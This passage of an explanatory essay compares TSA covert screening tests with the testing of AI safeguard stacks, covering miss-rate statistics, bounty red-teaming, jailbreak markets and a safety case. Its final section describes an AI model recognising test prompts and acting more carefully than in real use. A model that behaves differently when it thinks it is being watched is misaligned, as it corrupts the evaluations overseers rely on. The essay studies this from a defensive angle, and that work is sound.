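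In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra pictures. Eye tracking suggested that the extra pictures drew students' attention to shapes like the ones they had seen, without making them search more of each picture. An airport that mostly projects images of guns might therefore help screeners detect guns but do little for bombs. Letters on a plain background are much simpler than luggage, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that people adjust to how often they see each kind of item.

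Testing with images can also fail for administrative reasons. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013, so TSA couldn't reliably use the figures to judge its officers' performance nationally.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a stack catches every threat in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* independent threats in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives, to a close approximation:

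upper limit on the miss rate = 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 95% confidence, 300 tests without a miss show that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives Littlewood and colleagues' figure of 4,600 tests.

With one miss, an operator needs about 474 tests instead of 300 to show a miss rate below 1%. The 2015 covert tests were too few to show that a checkpoint was good. Even if officers had caught all 70 threats, the result would have been consistent with a miss rate of about 4%.

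Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question matters for AI tests, where a language model often judges whether an answer was harmful. If the grader misses harmful answers, the formula is applied to a false count of zero.

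The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a developer tries 30 attack methods with ten prompts each, and the stack blocks either all ten prompts for a method or none. The 300 tests contain only as much information as 30, so the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. The formula also gives no limit on how often attackers will succeed with methods that the tests left out.

Retries greatly increase the number of tests needed. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts below 5%, a developer needs *q* to be below about 0.005%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes roughly 58,000 blocked attempts in a row. Software can run that many, but they provide much weaker evidence if they are all variations on attacks the developer already knows.

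### Attacking the assembled stack

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. It directly tests how the system holds up against attackers who adapt, because the testers can learn from each failed attempt.

Cunningham and colleagues gave participants in a bounty programme access to the guarded model and eight forbidden questions. The participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. A language model graded each answer, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from the model without safeguards. Participants also reported how long they had spent developing their attacks.

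When counting attempts, the researchers included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people might have joined the programme just to use the model. Without a filter like this, ordinary use would have inflated the number of failed attacks and made the safeguards look stronger.

At the final design's rate of one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 5% chance of finding one. But because that rate is based on a single discovery, the true rate could be nearly five times as high, which would raise the chance to about 21%. Even this range is only a rough guide, because an attempt by a skilled person who has been working for a week is more likely to succeed than a beginner's. The time spent on each discovery might be a better measure of a stack's strength, if people report it accurately.

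A bounty can keep this kind of testing going after a model's release. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that pays for reported jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. The price is useful evidence, since safeguards offer little protection if a jailbreak for them costs very little. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody has found a weakness or that the people who found one would rather use it or sell it elsewhere.

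The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published principles for evaluating safeguards in 2025. Clymer and colleagues apply them by having a developer define the attacker and the harm, describe the safeguards, test them, and present the evidence as an argument. TSA's experience with local and outside testers is a good reason not to leave all the testing to the developer.

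### From test results to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, wrote an example for a hypothetical AI assistant. Their example allows that the safeguards might be broken, but tries to show that getting past them takes so much effort that few people would bother.

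In their main test, they give red-teamers a set of harmful requests and record how many each person gets answered as the hours pass. This produces a curve of successes over time rather than a single miss rate, so the result already includes the effects of retries and learning.

Account bans would interfere with this test, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their totals. A separate team measures that time by getting around the identity checks. For example, if a red-teamer takes 40 hours to get the answers and would have been banned 25 times, and each new account takes three hours, the total is 115 hours. This method is practical, but it assumes that the two kinds of effort add up. An attacker who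 works cautiously to avoid bans might take more or less time than the total.

The developer then estimates how this effort changes people's behaviour. The invented figures below start from 10,000 people who have considered causing some large-scale harm.

| Situation | Time an attack takes | People willing to spend that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 24 months | 10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6 months | 100 |
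| Assistant with safeguards that take 12 months to evade | 18 months | 20 |

The assistant adds 90 attackers without safeguards and ten with them. If all these attackers are equally likely to succeed, the safeguards remove eight-ninths of the added risk. If evading the safeguards took more than 18 months, using the assistant would be slower than doing without it, and the added risk would be close to zero. A stack with a known weakness can therefore be good enough if finding and using the weakness takes long enough.

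If somebody published a working universal jailbreak, the 12 months might shrink to an afternoon, and the assistant would add 90 attackers again. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and keeps red-teaming after release. It also has to forecast the risk a month ahead, and fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes a set limit. The month is a placeholder for however long a real developer would need.

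The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Starting with them is sensible because the model might help novices most, but the developer would need a separate argument for more capable groups, which weak layers are least likely to stop.

A safety case needs all of its main claims to be true, whereas a stack needs only one layer to stop the threat. The main test relies on four claims: that the requests resemble real ones, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use, that the red-teamers are at least as capable as the attackers, and that the model behaves as it would in real use. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. A second, separate test of the same claim would strengthen the argument, but adding another claim that has to be true would weaken it.

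### When the tested know it is a test

It is especially hard to check whether a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Airports have had the same problem with screeners. DHS OIG's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that between August 2003 and May 2004, staff there tracked covert testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, and warned screeners when one was approaching. TSA and the private company that ran the checkpoints had directed this practice and then ended it.

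In April 2006, TSA headquarters emailed roughly 388 staff about ongoing covert tests. A senior official tried to recall the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it. According to DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), four of them worked at airports the testers had yet to visit. TSA denied compromising the tests. It said that airport police had already spread the information, and that the employee who sent the email hadn't meant to tip anyone off. The inspector general was not persuaded, and objected that TSA had never told the testers about the leak.

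Warnings like these make the results look too good. The inspector general pointed out that they also make airports impossible to compare, because nobody knows which ones were warned. Suppose officers miss 80% of threats normally and 20% when they expect a test. If warnings reach a quarter of the tests, the measured miss rate is 65% rather than 80%, and an airport with more leaks will appear to have better officers.

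An AI model could recognise a test without being warned, perhaps because the situation in the prompt is too neat or the request is unusually blunt, much as officers recognise some projected threats. If it then behaves more carefully, the test will underestimate the miss rate of trained refusal and of any judge model that does the same. Keeping the test secret won't solve this, because the clues are in the prompt. A rule layer doesn't have this problem, since it gives the same result for the same text whether or not anyone is testing it.

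Developers could borrow TSA's method of comparing two kinds of test. They could give a model one set of ordinary test prompts and another closely modelled on real conversations, with equally harmful requests in both. If the model refuses many more of the ordinary test prompts, the results from that set are probably too favourable. If it refuses the same share of both, that is somewhat reassuring, although the model might have recognised both sets as tests.
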